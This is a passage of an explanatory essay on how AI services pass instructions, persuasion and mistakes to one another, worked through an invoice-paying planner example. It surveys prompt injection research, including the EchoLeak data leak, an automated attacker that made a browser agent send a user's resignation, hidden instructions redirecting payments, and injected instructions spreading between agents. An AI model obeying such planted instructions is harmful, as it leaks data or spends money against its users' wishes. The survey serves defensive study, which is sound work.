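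#### Bounded influence

Here the company decides in advance what an email from the boiler firm may change. Suppose the email may change only the total paid for the boiler job (from $0 to $5,000), the payment date, and whether the planner alerts an employee.

The condition can be stated in the style of noninterference. Let s be the state of the company's records and m the report that arrives. Let named(s, m) be the planner's decisions about the three named things, and let rest(s, m) be everything else it does. Then, for every state s and any two permitted reports m and m′,

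rest(s, m) = rest(s, m′), and named(s, m) lies within R(s)

where R(s) is the range the company has set. (If the planner's model chooses words partly at random, the comparison has to use the same random choices on both sides.) If the company names nothing, this becomes no influence. If it names everything and sets no limits, there is no protection.

With these limits, the misread amount cannot cost more than $5,000. The hidden instruction cannot redirect the money or delay the painters' advance, but it could still make the planner pay the boiler firm too much and too early. The misleading truth still makes the company overpay by the full $1,200, because $4,800 is within the range. A smaller misreading, such as $4,980 for $4,800, would also get through.

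To enforce the first half of the condition, the enforcer has to know that the boiler firm's email was the reason for holding back the painters' advance. A cap on payments isn't enough, because holding back the advance means paying the painters nothing on Friday, which no cap would forbid. The enforcer doesn't have to know whether any email is true.

The same rule also limits how the planner can respond to bad news. It can alert an employee to the crack, but it can't hold the painters' advance, because nobody foresaw that a boiler email should affect the painters. Bounded influence rules out responses the company didn't anticipate, and these are often most useful when the news is unexpected.

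#### Robust receiver

The last definition places the requirement on the planner. It extends the strictest case in Rushby's work on certification, in which engineers show that a component is safe without assuming anything about its neighbours. For example, the planner's specification might require it to order no more than $5,000 in total for the boiler job, send money only to accounts on file, and refer any request beyond those limits to an employee.

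If the planner meets this specification whatever it reads, the $48,000 goes to an employee, and the intruder gets no money. The planner also handles the bad news properly now. An employee hears about the $9,000, and the planner can hold the painters' advance because the specification doesn't forbid it. But the hidden instruction can also make it hold the advance. The company could close this gap by requiring that the painters always be paid on time, but then the planner couldn't hold the advance in response to true news, such as the cracked boiler.

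Bounded influence and the robust receiver are therefore different requirements, even when they use the same limits. Bounded influence restricts what a message can change, but doesn't require the planner to behave well. A planner that always paid the painters twice would satisfy it, as long as no email made a difference. The robust receiver requires the planner to behave well, as far as the specification describes good behaviour, and allows messages to affect anything the specification doesn't cover.

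The specification doesn't stop the misleading truth either, since a payment of $4,800 meets it. A stronger specification, such as "pay only for the hours the firm worked," would rule out that payment, but no planner could meet it from the emails alone. An honest firm that had worked forty hours could send the same two sentences. The planner would have the same text and the same records in both cases, but the specification would require $4,800 in one and $3,600 in the other. A more capable model wouldn't help, so the company would have to give the planner another source, such as a timesheet from someone who was in the building.

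So a specification for a robust receiver can depend only on what the planner can find out without trusting the message. Someone also has to prove that the planner meets the specification for every text the reader might send, and nobody has done so for a planner built on a language model.

### The results side by side

| | (a) No influence | (b) Correct content | (c) Bounded influence | (d) Robust receiver |
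|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,800 misread as $48,000 | No effect | Does not cross | Costs at most $5,000 | Goes to an employee |
| Hidden instruction | No effect | Crosses if the reader copies it faithfully | Cannot change the account or delay the painters' advance | Cannot change the account, but can delay the painters' advance |
| Misleading "forty hours" | No effect | Crosses | Company overpays by $1,200 | Company overpays by $1,200 |
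| True news of the crack | No effect | Crosses once someone has verified it | Employee hears, but the painters' advance goes out | Employee hears, and the planner can hold the painters' advance |
| Useful communication lost | All of it | Anything nobody can verify in time | Responses the company did not foresee | Responses the specification forbids |
| What the enforcer must know | Which service is sending to which | The facts and, for misleading truths, what the planner will infer | The planner's possible actions, their limits, and which message caused each | The planner's specification, and how the planner responds to every permitted message |

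Only no influence blocks all three bad emails, but it also discards the good one. The other three definitions have to handle claims whose truth can't be judged from the text alone. "The repair will cost $9,000" might come from an honest firm or a dishonest one, and a boundary that examines only the sentence has to treat both alike. Correct content addresses this by giving the enforcer facts from outside the message. Under bounded influence and the robust receiver, the planner may still believe something false, but the company's resulting losses are limited.

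## Messages that act as instructions or persuade

Partition B's program uses the fuel figure only to work out whether the aircraft can reach its destination. A wrong figure can make that answer wrong, but it cannot make the program work on a different question. The planner has no such protection, because the text it receives can change which task it performs as well as the information it uses.

### Why text is a stronger channel than a number

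Engineers write B's program, f, before any message arrives. When a message x arrives, B computes f(x), and the sender chooses only x. The message is a whole number of kilograms from 0 to 600, so the engineers could test B on all 601 possible messages.

A language model also computes a fixed function, but its input is everything in the context window, including the company's instructions, its records and the reader's report. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model gives each possible next token a probability, the software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. The planner's program, in the usual sense ("compare the bill with the order, and pay if they match"), is made of tokens in the same sequence as the bill, and any of these tokens can affect how the model uses the others.

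Testing every message is also impossible, because a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰⁰ different 200-word sequences. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list the meaningful ones and test only those.

Developers usually put markers in the context window to show which text came from the company and which came from outside. Models learn during training to take account of these markers. But in an ordinary model the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the calculation prevents the model from following an instruction that they label as data.

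An AI assistant can wrongly act on requests in a message even when no one is attacking it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant told to summarise some emails and never to act on requests in them. One email, from a colleague, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the assistant sent it, although the colleague was plainly writing to a person. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw found in mid-2025 that meant a crafted email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything.

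### Measuring the separation

To measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart, Zverev and colleagues treat it as a function g with two arguments, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task s, some data d and a short extra request x, which they call a probe. They then compare what the model does when the probe is among the data with what it does when the probe is among the instructions:

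sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here g gives a probability for every possible output, D measures how different two such sets of probabilities are, and E is the average over the tasks, data and probes of interest.

Suppose the task is to judge whether a text about a disappointing product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The model should answer the probe if it appears in the instructions, but treat it as part of the text to judge if it appears in the data. A model that joins its two arguments, the instructions and the data, gets the same input either way, so it scores zero.

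Noninterference requires that deleting an action change nothing for the observer, while the separation score measures whether moving a request changes the output. The score therefore suits services that are supposed to communicate, since it allows the data to influence the answer as much as the task requires. But it records only that the two outputs differ, and both could be bad.

Nobody can compare probabilities over all possible texts, so the practical score uses a dataset of 9,160 examples. Each example has a word that is very likely to appear in the output if the model answers the probe and very unlikely to appear otherwise. For the probe about crows, the word is "murder". Among the examples where the word appears when the probe is an instruction, the score is the share where it does not appear when the probe is data.

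The nine models tested scored between 13.3% and 73.2% without special treatment. More capable models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. The team suspects that weaker models scored higher because they struggled to do two tasks at once, whereas stronger ones did both. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, but GPT-4 had helped to generate the dataset. Even with that prompt, it answered hundreds of probes that it should have treated as text.

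Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, raised the average for the seven openly available models from 37.5% to 95.5%. It also made them less useful, as the share of probes they answered when they should have fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. These models are old, and later work found a less severe trade-off, but in 2024 this result was a good reason to doubt that training could solve the problem.

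### Training models to rank their sources

Most later training aims to teach models an instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024. Each source of text gets a rank, and the model should follow the higher-ranking source when two conflict. OpenAI's current version ranks the provider's system messages first, then the developer's messages, then the user's, and then text returned by tools.

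Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Let F₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th source's instructions allow. Going down the ranks,

Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is left, and Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁ otherwise

So the model follows a lower-ranking instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one, and ignores it if it can't.

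The instruction hidden in the boiler firm's invoice asked for $9,000 to go to a new account and for all other payments to wait. The company allows payments only to accounts on file, so no response to the first request can satisfy both the company and the intruder, and the planner ignores it. But if the company never told the planner when to pay the painters, holding their advance breaks no rule, so the formula, taken literally, requires the planner to obey the intruder's second request.

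The OpenAI team calls text from tools untrusted and presumably wouldn't want this. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which such text may inform the model but has no authority to instruct it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) covers both cases by defining prompt injection as untrusted content that a model wrongly treats as an active instruction or wrongly allows to override a higher-ranking one.

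To train a model, Guo and colleagues wrote simple high-ranking rules that a short program can check, such as never revealing a certain PIN. A second model wrote, tested and revised lower-ranking messages designed to make the first model break the rule. The first model received a reward when it kept the rule. To discourage it from refusing everything, the team added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as failure.

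This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests, including some quite unlike the training tasks, from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. However, people liked its style somewhat less, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

That internal set is fixed, however, and real attackers can try again, so the team paid 127 people to attack the models, let them refine their attempts, and offered a bounty for success. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained model. When a second copy of the model checked the responses, the rate was 7.1%. An automated attacker had little success against the retrained model at first, but its success rate climbed as it trained,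 though more slowly when responses were checked.

McCauley and his co-authors, who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, give a broader picture. They ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models kept to the system's instructions in 84.6% of cases when a user contradicted them, but kept to the user's task in only 69.6% of cases when text from a tool interfered. The second average hides a wide range. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, while one large open model, Qwen 3 235B, scored 5.4%. The results also depended on what the inserted text tried to change:

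| What the text from the tool tried to change | Average share of cases in which models resisted |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of information | 80.3% |
| Which actions the model takes | 77.7% |
| The details or target of an action | 76.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness of what the model reports | 66.7% |
| The user's goal or the steps it requires | 66.6% |
| Language and format of the answer | 49.8% |

The accuracy row matters most for the company's reader, because its only task is to report emails. When the inserted text contained an instruction to misreport the document it came from, models resisted only 45.4% of the time on average. An explicit warning about text from tools helped some models a great deal. With a detailed warning, Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9% across all the tests of such text, but Qwen hardly changed.

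### Marking data inside the model

With this kind of training, the model must infer from context which tokens are instructions. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the model represents the text. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is normally the same wherever the token appears. In ASIDE, the surrounding software marks which tokens are data, and the model rotates their embeddings by 90 degrees, replacing each pair of numbers (a, b) with (−b, a). The software labels text by its source, not its content, so an email can't change its own label.

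The team then trained the models on ordinary tasks with no examples of attacks. Their separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of models that had only markers and a prompt, with little loss of usefulness. On one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, and on a test in which users attacked a model's own rules, it didn't improve.

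The rotation seems to cause the improvement. When the researchers gave the hidden instructions ordinary embeddings and changed nothing else, the model followed them almost twice as often.

ASIDE's marking of tokens as instructions or data differs from a partition because the model's later layers can use the mark or disregard it, depending on what they have learned. In the ASIDE model that the team examined, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the start of processing, yet models built this way still followed many hidden instructions. A processor, by contrast, will not run a memory page marked as non-executable.

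ASIDE's results come from single exchanges with fairly small models (7 to 13 billion parameters). Instructions and data are harder to separate in the planner's work, because an employee may quote a supplier's email and then tell the planner to do what the supplier asks.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Instructions disguised as data are an old problem in software, most famously in attacks on databases. Programs give commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the database may execute part of the visitor's text. This attack is called SQL injection. Websites can reliably prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

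In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting a similar cure for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that a database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He says that training models to prefer instructions, or highlighting the data for them, imposes a distinction that the technology doesn't have.

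He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises assuming that some attacks will succeed, using ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can do, and reconsidering the use of a language model if the remaining risk is intolerable.

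ASIDE complicates part of this argument because it gives a model different representations of instructions and data, but the conclusion still holds because different representations don't force the model to behave differently. Better engineering also wouldn't remove the difficulty that the planner has to act on the meaning of an invoice, whereas a database doesn't need to act on the meaning of a visitor's name and so loses nothing by never treating it as a command. "Please pay $4,800 by Friday" is a request from an outsider, and the company wants the planner to consider it. The planner should pay because the company's rules say to pay bills that match an order, and not simply because the firm asked. An observer can't tell which reason the planner acted on until someone sends a request that the rules wouldn't support.

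OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about a browser that can act on a user's behalf, also says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams against people. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, which found an email that led the browser's agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The company used such discoveries to train a more resistant version, and still expects to reduce the real-world risk substantially.

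### Whether better training could be good enough

An AI service can be worth using even if prompt injection remains possible. Companies let human clerks pay bills although fraudsters sometimes fool them, because the losses are smaller than the benefits. On this view, the planner has to be about as hard to fool as a careful clerk. OpenAI has a similar goal. It wants users to be able to trust its AI as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

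There is evidence for this view. Guo and colleagues' gains carried over to attacks and tasks the model had not trained on, which matters when a company can't predict what it will receive. Their usefulness results were also much better than those from 2024. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports better handling of conflicts among five ranks and far less unnecessary refusal than a standard training method. In addition, attackers usually have to practise, and David C points out that their failed attempts may expose them.

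The amount at stake matters as much as the success rate. Suppose the company receives 200 malicious emails a year and one in a thousand works. If a successful email can cost the company at most $5,000, the expected loss is at most $1,000 a year, and a sensible company might accept it. If a successful email can cost up to $1 million, the same success rate gives an expected loss of up to $200,000 a year. Better training and a hard limit on payments therefore support each other, and relying on training is easier to justify when the limit is already in place.

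The weak point is the assumption that one in a thousand is a stable rate. An attacker doesn't choose emails at random, and will reuse whatever works. In the human tests of OpenAI's retrained model, 0.4% of individual attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 33% chance of at least one success. Attempts aren't independent, and the real chance was lower than this implies. Testers averaged 52 attempts per task and succeeded in 11.7% of tasks, whereas independence would predict 19%. Still, repeated attempts clearly made success more likely.

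Claude Opus 4.6 had no failures in 1,824 scenarios, but its true failure rate could still be about 0.16%. Future attacks may also differ from those in the test, and the rate could then be higher. Chhabra and colleagues cite a study in which attackers achieved a 50% success rate against eight defences by adapting to them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams because people can learn to recognise scams, while only the developer can repair a model. This is a fair point about responsibility, though a developer can retrain a model much faster than a company can retrain its staff. A more serious problem with the comparison is that a fraudster has to fool each clerk separately, while an email that works on one copy of a model will probably work on other copies with similar instructions, and thousands of companies may be using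 them. A reusable attack could cost all of those companies money on the same day, so the average loss is a poor guide to losses in the worst year.

### From one service to the next

An instruction can spread further if the service that obeys it also writes it into its own messages. Lee and Tiwari described this in 2024 and called it prompt infection. As *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work, one compromised agent (an AI service that takes actions over several steps) can pass malicious instructions to others through ordinary cooperation. The paper also reviews a 2025 study of an attack called CORBA, in which a malicious pattern passed repeatedly between agents and suppressed useful work across the network.

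Whether the instruction spreads depends partly on the number of connections between services. Suppose a compromised service sends the instruction to k others, and each obeys it and passes it on with probability q. The first service then compromises kq others on average. The instruction tends to spread if kq is above one and to die out if it is below one.

If ten services all write to one another, k is 9. If q is 30%, roughly the average failure rate for text from tools in *IH-Benchmark*, then kq is 2.7 and the instruction spreads. If better training reduces q to 5%, kq is 0.45 and the instruction usually stops spreading. This favours training, because a defence that fails one time in twenty could still protect most of a network. These figures are only illustrative, because the benchmark measured whether models obeyed an instruction, and a model that obeys one doesn't necessarily pass it on.

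The company's three services form a chain instead. The instruction has to get past the reader, the planner and the payer, and if each independently fails to stop it 30% of the time, it gets through 2.7% of the time. But if all three run on the same model, wording that gets past the reader may well get past the others, and the chance could be much closer to 30%. Adding another copy of the same model to the chain might then add very little protection.

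Services may also trust each other too much. Chhabra and colleagues cite tests by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94.4% of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and 100% were vulnerable to attacks that exploited trust between agents. If both tests used the same agents, at least one agent resisted prompt injection but was vulnerable to an attack through another agent. These percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as 18 agents. They also measure how many agents an attack could defeat, not how often it would succeed, so they are weak evidence of how far an instruction would spread in practice.

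In their survey, Jing and colleagues report that how services are connected, how messages are routed and how memory is shared determine how fast a compromise spreads. Shared memory is especially troublesome because an instruction stored there can take effect long after the original message has gone. Researchers have tried having a separate agent check the others, monitoring the network for unusual patterns, and dividing memory so that fewer services share it. Jing and colleagues suggest that divided memory, separate privileges and network monitoring may stay effective longer than general prompt filters. This is a judgement about design, because the survey does not give spread rates with and without each defence.

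### Persuasion without a command

Suppose the intruder gives up on hidden instructions and writes: "The boiler firm's bank closed its old account on Monday. Payments sent there will be lost." The message contains no instructions, but a planner that is supposed to pay the firm and believes the message has a good reason to look for a new account number. The intruder can supply one in the next sentence.

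Persuasion works by getting the receiver to believe something rather than to obey an instruction. The instruction hierarchy does little against it because there are no conflicting instructions to resolve. In Guo and colleagues' formula, a plain statement leaves the set of permitted responses unchanged. The statement affects which of those responses the planner chooses, but the formula doesn't specify that choice. Perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't help either, because a model is supposed to take the content of data into account. If the company allows payments only to accounts on file, the money is safe from this message, but the planner may still delay a payment that it now believes would be lost.

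Attackers seem to be moving toward persuasion. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through false stories and misplaced trust. If so, defences that look for commands will become less useful even if their detection improves.

Other AI services can be persuasive too. In a debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and may then change their own. Developers use debates because a model may notice its mistake when it sees a better argument. Jing and colleagues conclude that harmful content can also spread as models discuss, criticize and reach a consensus, even if no single message overrides the receiver's instructions. They cite work by Amayuelas and colleagues on attacks within such debates, and by Ju and colleagues on the spread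 of manipulated knowledge among agents.

A model that gives up a correct answer in a debate isn't necessarily reasoning badly. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and three models that each get 80% of such questions right. One model answers A, then learns that the other two both answered B. If all three worked independently, the odds in favour of B are

(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) : (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 4 : 1

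The first model should therefore switch to B, and in one case out of five it will abandon a correct answer. If one of the other two models had copied the other, there would be only one independent answer on each side and the odds would be even. If an attacker controlled both, their agreement would be no evidence for B. The two messages giving the answer B could have the same wording in all three cases. A model that never changed its answer would be safe from false consensus, but there would be no point in including it in a debate.

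If the company put a perfect filter between the reader and the planner, one that removed every command and let every statement through, the planner would not receive the hidden instruction in the boiler firm's invoice. It would still receive the story of the closed account. The filter also would not help if the invoice had contained a hidden command to misreport the amount, because the reader would have obeyed it before its report reached the filter. The planner would receive only the statement that the firm is owed $48,000.

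The filter would also remove "please pay by Friday", which the planner needs. One fix is to turn each command into a statement that says who made it, such as "the firm asks for payment by Friday". This helps because it reminds the planner that the request comes from outside the company. But the hidden instruction would then arrive as "the invoice asks for all other payments to wait", which is true, and the planner would still have to judge whether there was a good reason for it.

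## Mistakes passed on and mistakes held in common

The company can lose money even if nobody attacks it. Suppose the boiler firm scans its $4,800 invoice with a coffee stain just after the last digit, and the reader takes the stain for a zero and reports $48,000. If the planner sees only the report, it can get the wrong figure only from the reader, and the mistake has propagated. If the planner can also see the scan, it may take the stain for a zero too, even without the report. This is a common-cause error, in which several services make the same mistake because of a shared origin, with no message passing between them.

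The test behind noninterference can distinguish these cases by deleting the reader's actions and running the planner again. If the planner no longer arrives at $48,000, a better boundary between the two services might have stopped the mistake. If it still does, no boundary between them could have helped, because the planner makes the mistake even without the reader.

### How readily services adopt a mistake

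A mistake spreads only if the service that receives it adopts it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) planted a single false claim in groups of AI services and tracked how many adopted it. A service counted if its output implied the claim or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. Between 82% and 100% of the services eventually adopted the claim, depending on how they were connected, and all of them did when a central hub connected the group.

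The team models the spread round by round:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that service i holds the claim in round t, and the product covers every service j whose messages i reads. β is the chance that a service holding the claim passes it to i in one round, and δ is the chance that i drops it. In the best-fitting version, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and δ was never above 0.025, so the services picked up the claim easily and almost never corrected themselves. Even with δ at 0.025, a service that heard nothing more about the claim would have an even chance of still holding it 27 rounds later.

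A rare claim tends to spread if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, roughly the factor by which the number of routes grows with each extra step. This extends the earlier estimate for malicious instructions to networks of any shape. But ρ is zero for a one-way chain such as the company's, because messages never loop back, so the criterion can't be met for the reader, the planner and the payer. A mistake can't multiply in that chain, but it only has to reach the payer once to do harm. If β were 0.92 at both steps, it would reach the payer 85% of the time.

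Mistakes can also shrink along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three language models on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The score runs from 0 to 1 and partly measures how little an answer's claims resemble a set of reference facts, so 0.422 doesn't mean 42% of the claims were false. But factual accuracy fell too, from 0.789 to 0.769. The team suggests that repeated revision can weaken or compress true content while removing unsupported claims.

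The equation hᵢ = αhᵢ₋₁ + c can describe a chain of models, where hᵢ is the error score of the i-th answer, α is the share of the previous score that carries over, and c is what the question contributes, for example by being ambiguous. If α is below one, the effect of the first model's errors fades and the score settles at c/(1 − α). With α = 0.5 and c = 0.1, it settles at 0.2 however bad the first answer was. Filtering the messages would reduce α, but c would remain because every model reads the same question.

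These results differ from Xie and colleagues', probably because the two teams tracked different things. A deliberately planted claim may be more persistent than the average claim in a model's answer, since many of those claims are weak and a fresh look at the question could remove them.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, asked whether measurements of individual services could predict how a whole system responds to a mistake. They ran each system with and without a planted error, and a separate language model scored how much each service's input and output differed between the two runs. From these scores they estimated how strongly each service responds to an error, then combined the estimates along the system's connections. For example, if the planner passed on 60% of a discrepancy and the payer 50%, the chain would pass on 30%. The actual method tracks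 four kinds of error at once, so it uses matrices instead of single numbers.

The predictions were good at ranking situations by how much damage an error would do, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85, but much worse at predicting the amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for a method that ignored the connections. An engineer who wanted to certify AI services separately, as Rushby considered for aircraft software, could use such measurements to find where an error would do the most damage, but not to guarantee a limit on that damage.

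### What a coordinator adds

Many systems have a coordinator, a service that assigns work to the others and checks their results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares such systems with other arrangements across 260 configurations of models, tasks and structures. It reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a central coordinator.

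These figures estimate, from logs of what the agents did, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The last column below, calculated from the paper's average success rates, compares how often each arrangement failed.

| Arrangement | Reported error amplification | Average success rate | Failures relative to one agent |
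|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The paper puts the ratio of failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these averages imply, but both are far below 17. Once the team accounted for other features of the systems, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on performance.

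The independent agents also never wrote to one another, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. The 17.2 figure therefore can't measure how mistakes pass between agents, although it may indicate what happens when nothing compares their work.

A coordinator reduced some kinds of error more than others. Single agents left out a fact they had already established in 15.8–25.2% of cases, and a coordinator reduced this to 8.3%. Contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. Numerical errors, such as mistakes in rounding or converting units, fell only from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. This is probably because a coordinator can notice a gap or a contradiction by comparing the outputs, whereas a wrong number often looks just like a right one, as the thruster data did to the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators.

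Coordination also introduced new errors. Agents under a coordinator misunderstood a message or interfered with each other in 1.8% of cases. When they could also write to each other directly, that rate rose to 12.4%, and numerical errors rose to 26.4%, higher than for a single agent.

The exchange helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one agent could study company filings while another studied the news. Independent agents reached about 55%, so most of the gain came from dividing the work. In a planning game based on Minecraft, a coordinator lowered the score from 56.8% to 28.2%. In one task, a single agent made a wall from six blocks of stone in three steps. The coordinated system had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the recipe was available instantly and every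 agent could already see the inventory. All the systems had the same total limit on text, so these messages left less room for reasoning.

A coordinator is therefore most useful when a single agent often fails and the work splits into parts that agents can do separately. It is more likely to do harm when each step depends on the last, or when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time, the team's estimated threshold. The company's payments are sequential because the planner can't begin until the reader has finished.

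### The same mistake in every input

A coordinator has little to compare if every service starts from the same wrong information. Yu and colleagues tested this with questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They planted an error either in one service's input or in the input that all the services shared. Averaged over six ways of connecting the services, an error in one service's input reduced accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. An error in the shared input reduced it by 16 to 27 points.

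More discussion didn't reliably help. When the services exchanged messages freely, an error in the shared input cut the smaller Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 38% to 8%. When the same model worked in rounds of feedback, accuracy fell only from 34% to 28%. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but it lost 21 to 33 percentage points when the shared input was wrong.

A natural explanation is that when only one service was misled, the others still had the correct facts and could overrule it, but when all of them were misled, their agreement made the mistake look confirmed. The comparison is imperfect because planting the error in the shared input also exposes more services to it. It would be fairer to plant a different error in each service.

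The small loss from a single planted error is compatible with Xie and colleagues' finding that nearly every service adopts a planted claim, because a service can adopt a false claim and still answer correctly if the answer doesn't depend on it. Systems that start with an accuracy below 40% also have fewer correct answers to lose.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers met the problem of shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate people write several programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes a majority vote. If the programs fail independently, the system should fail extremely rarely. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

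Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

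Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one California program failed in all of those cases. By chance, the two should have failed together less than once in the whole experiment.

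The students made these mistakes separately. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer keeps only a few digits. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' understanding, not to flaws in the specification. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs, possibly because ordinary testing catches individual slips but misses mistakes that come naturally to many people.

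In their counts, a single program failed in about 702 cases per million on average. In a group of three, at least two programs failed in about 37 cases per million, averaged over every possible group. Voting would therefore have made failures roughly 19 times rarer. An engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would have been right to use a vote, but would have greatly overestimated its safety by expecting only about one failure per million.

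Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. The original claim was fairly modest, because the result came from one small application and didn't show that the method never works. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't establish independence at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical systems need. If two programs are allowed to fail together only once in a billion hours, one computer would have to run for about 114,000 years, on average, to produce a single joint failure.

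### What a shared error does to a vote

The effect is easy to calculate in a small case. Suppose three services vote on a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

Now suppose that something misleads all three at once in 5% of cases. If each service is still wrong 10% of the time overall, it must err separately in a fraction r of the remaining cases, where 0.05 + 0.95r = 0.10. This gives r ≈ 0.053, and the chance of a wrong majority is

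0.05 + 0.95 × [3r²(1 − r) + r³] ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%

The shared error roughly doubles the failure rate of the vote. Testing the services one at a time wouldn't reveal this, because each is 90% accurate in both cases. Adding more services also does much less than independence would suggest:

| Number of services voting | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, 5% shared error |
|---|---|---|
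| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

The right-hand column cannot fall below 5%. Putting each of the company's nine services in a perfect sandbox would not change the figure, because it is already calculated for services that send each other nothing.

A shared error also makes a unanimous answer less reliable. If three services make independent errors, their unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 times, but with the 5% shared error it is wrong about once in 17. If the company sends only disagreements to an employee, the employee won't see the shared mistakes.

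### Language models that err alike

Language models have made it easy to produce many programs for the same task, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the idea again. Systems in which several models vote on an answer use the same idea. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

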